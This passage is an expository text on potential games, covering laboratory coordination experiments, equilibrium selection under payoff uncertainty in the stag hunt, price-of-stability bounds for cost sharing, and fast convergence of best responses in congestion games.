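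Each of the six sessions had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. First-round efforts did not differ significantly between the low-cost and high-cost sessions. Efforts then rose in the low-cost sessions, averaging 159 over the last three rounds, and fell in the high-cost sessions, averaging 126. All three low-cost sessions ended with higher average effort than any high-cost session, which would happen one time in 20 if cost had no effect.

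The potential maximiser therefore predicts the direction but not the level. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, efforts did not tend to drift towards the ends of the range after the first six or seven rounds. Sessions with the same cost also differed. In the high-cost session that began with the lowest efforts, the average fell to 112, compared with 131 and 135 in the other two.

Goeree and Holt account for the gap with noise. Instead of P, they maximise the expected value of P plus τ times the entropy of the players' choices, which measures how spread out those choices are. With τ = 7.4, estimated from these sessions, the predicted averages are 154 and 126. With the same τ, they predicted 154 and 129 for groups of three at costs of 1/10 and 1/2. Efforts in the high-cost session ended close to the prediction, but those in the low-cost session rose to the top of the range and stayed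 there. The result at c = 1/2 is informative because P is flat across the equilibria at that cost for two players but not for three. It also fits Knez and Camerer's earlier finding that coordination at this cost worsens most when a group grows from two to three.

Randomly matched players may also fail to reach the maximiser. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, each of three players receives the middle effort instead of the lowest, minus their own cost. For c below ½, P is highest when two players choose 170 and the third chooses 110, but randomly matched players have no way to decide who will choose 110. With c = 0.4, about two thirds of the final choices were within 10 of either 110 or 170, and the averages in the two sessions were 136 and 138, below the 150 that the maximiser would give.

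### Doubts about the other players' payoffs

Another reason to focus on the potential maximiser doesn't depend on players making mistakes. Players may be slightly unsure of one another's payoffs, and even this slight doubt rules out some equilibria.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that player 1 in the stag hunt has hurt his leg and will hunt hare whatever happens. A number t takes each value 0, 1, 2, … with probability 0.01 · 0.99ᵗ, and player 1's leg is hurt exactly when t = 0. Player 1 learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains t, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it. Stag is worth hunting only if the other player hunts it with probability at least ¾.

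1. If t = 0, player 1 hunts hare.
2. If player 2 learns that t is 0 or 1, the probability of 0 is slightly more than ½. Player 1 is then more likely than not to hunt hare, so player 2 does too.
3. If player 1 learns that t is 1 or 2, the probability of 1 is slightly more than ½, and in that case player 2 hunts hare. So player 1 does too.
4. The same argument applies to every later pair of numbers.

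In this example, nobody ever hunts stag, although both legs are sound 99% of the time. Ui proved in 2001 that rare doubts of this kind cannot rule out a unique potential maximiser in a finite game. His result covers situations where players share the same prior probabilities, and each player either has the original payoffs or has one strategy that is strictly best whatever the others do. If players with such a strategy are rare enough, then in some equilibrium the players choose the maximiser with probability close to 1.

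The expected value of P works as a potential for the whole situation, because when a player with the original payoffs changes his plan for one piece of information, expected P changes by his expected gain times the probability that he receives that information. So if the others' plans are fixed and the players with a dominant strategy use it, a set of plans that maximises expected P is an equilibrium.

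Let q be the probability that at least one player has unusual payoffs, R the difference between the highest and lowest values of P, and g the difference between the highest and second-highest. If all the ordinary players choose their part of the maximiser, expected P is at least max P − qR. If r is the probability that the players don't choose the maximiser, expected P is at most max P − rg, so the best plans have r ≤ qR/g. In the stag hunt, R = 3 and g = 2, so with q = 1% there is an equilibrium in which both hunt hare at least 98.5% of the time.

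### Is the maximiser good for the players?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, the profile that maximises the potential can be worse for every player than some other profile. But we can guarantee something about how good the maximiser is when bounds relate the potential to the players' total cost.

Sharing the cost of facilities is such a case. Each facility has a fixed price, and its users split it equally. A facility with price c and k users costs each of them c/k, so Rosenthal's formula gives a cost potential K = −P that adds up

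c · (1 + ½ + … + 1/k) = c · H(k)

over the facilities in use. The players' total cost C is simply the sum of the prices of those facilities. H(k) lies between 1 and H(n), so C ≤ K ≤ H(n) · C at every profile. Let m be a profile that minimises K and o one that minimises C. Then

C(m) ≤ K(m) ≤ K(o) ≤ H(n) · C(o).

Since m is an equilibrium, some equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the lowest possible total. The price of stability is the ratio of the lowest equilibrium cost to the lowest possible total. Anshelevich and colleagues coined the term and proved this bound for networks. H(n) grows slowly, from about 2.9 for 10 players to about 7.5 for 1,000.

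The bound is the best possible. Suppose three people can split the cost of a shared line priced at 1.10, or buy private lines for 1, ½ and ⅓. If all three share, each pays 0.37, so the third leaves. The other two then pay 0.55 each, so the second leaves, and the first leaves too, since a private line costs 1 and the shared line now costs 1.10. In the only equilibrium, all three buy private lines, for a total of 1.83. As the price of the shared line falls towards 1, the ratio of this total to the cost of sharing approaches 1.83, which is H(3).

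Other equilibria can be much worse than the minimiser of K. Suppose ten people choose between a line that costs 1 and one that costs 9.90. If all ten are on the expensive line, each pays 0.99 and would pay 1 by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium, though it costs almost ten times as much as the other line. But a single mistake can undo it. If one person moves and loses a cent, each of the others can then cut their cost from 1.10 to 0.50 by following.

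When each resource's cost is a linear function of its number of users with nonnegative coefficients, the sum of the arrival costs is between half the total cost and all of it. The same chain of inequalities shows that the total cost at a potential maximiser is at most twice the optimum. The corresponding bound for the worst equilibrium is 5/2 times the optimum.

### Good outcomes before equilibrium

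In linear congestion games, total cost can become low long before the players reach an equilibrium, as in Fanelli and colleagues' result on best responses. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, prove this for players who move only for sizeable gains, using an inequality that holds at every profile:

C ≤ 2.5 · C(o) + 2G,

where G is the sum of the savings that each player could make by moving alone. If the total cost is far above 2.5 times the optimum, somebody can therefore save a lot.

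Suppose the player with the largest possible saving moves each time. As long as G is more than a fraction δ of C, that player saves more than δC/n, which is at least δK/n, so K shrinks by more than the fraction δ/n. Within about (n/δ) · log(K₀/K₁) moves, where K₀ is the starting value of K and K₁ its minimum, G therefore falls to at most δC, and the inequality gives C ≤ 2.5 · C(o)/(1 − 2δ). With 10 players, δ = 0.05 and a starting K 1,000 times its minimum, it takes at most about 1,400 moves to reach a total cost below 2.8 times the optimum.

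No one has to choose which player moves next. Awerbuch and colleagues prove that the number of turns is still polynomial if every player gets at least one turn in every T and moves only when he can cut his cost by more than a small percentage. The theorem covers games in which players have different routes available. Skopalik and Vöcking found that in such games, reaching even an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially many moves. The total cost C may rise again later, but K never does, and C is at most 2K, so C stays below about five times the optimum.

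| Game | Limit of total cost or payoff, compared with the optimum |
|---|---|
| Congestion game with linear costs | cost at most about 2.5 times |
| The same with players of different sizes | cost at most about 2.618 times |
| Max-Cut game | payoff at least about half |
| Market sharing, where sellers in a market split its value | payoff at least about half |

In the last two games, each mover must also choose his best response.

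The percentage threshold matters. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a linear congestion game in which players who accept any gain, however small, can still have a total cost of order √n/log n times the optimum after exponentially many best responses, even though everyone keeps getting turns. They also cite a result by Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos that a single round of best responses in a linear congestion game can leave the total cost at order n times the optimum.
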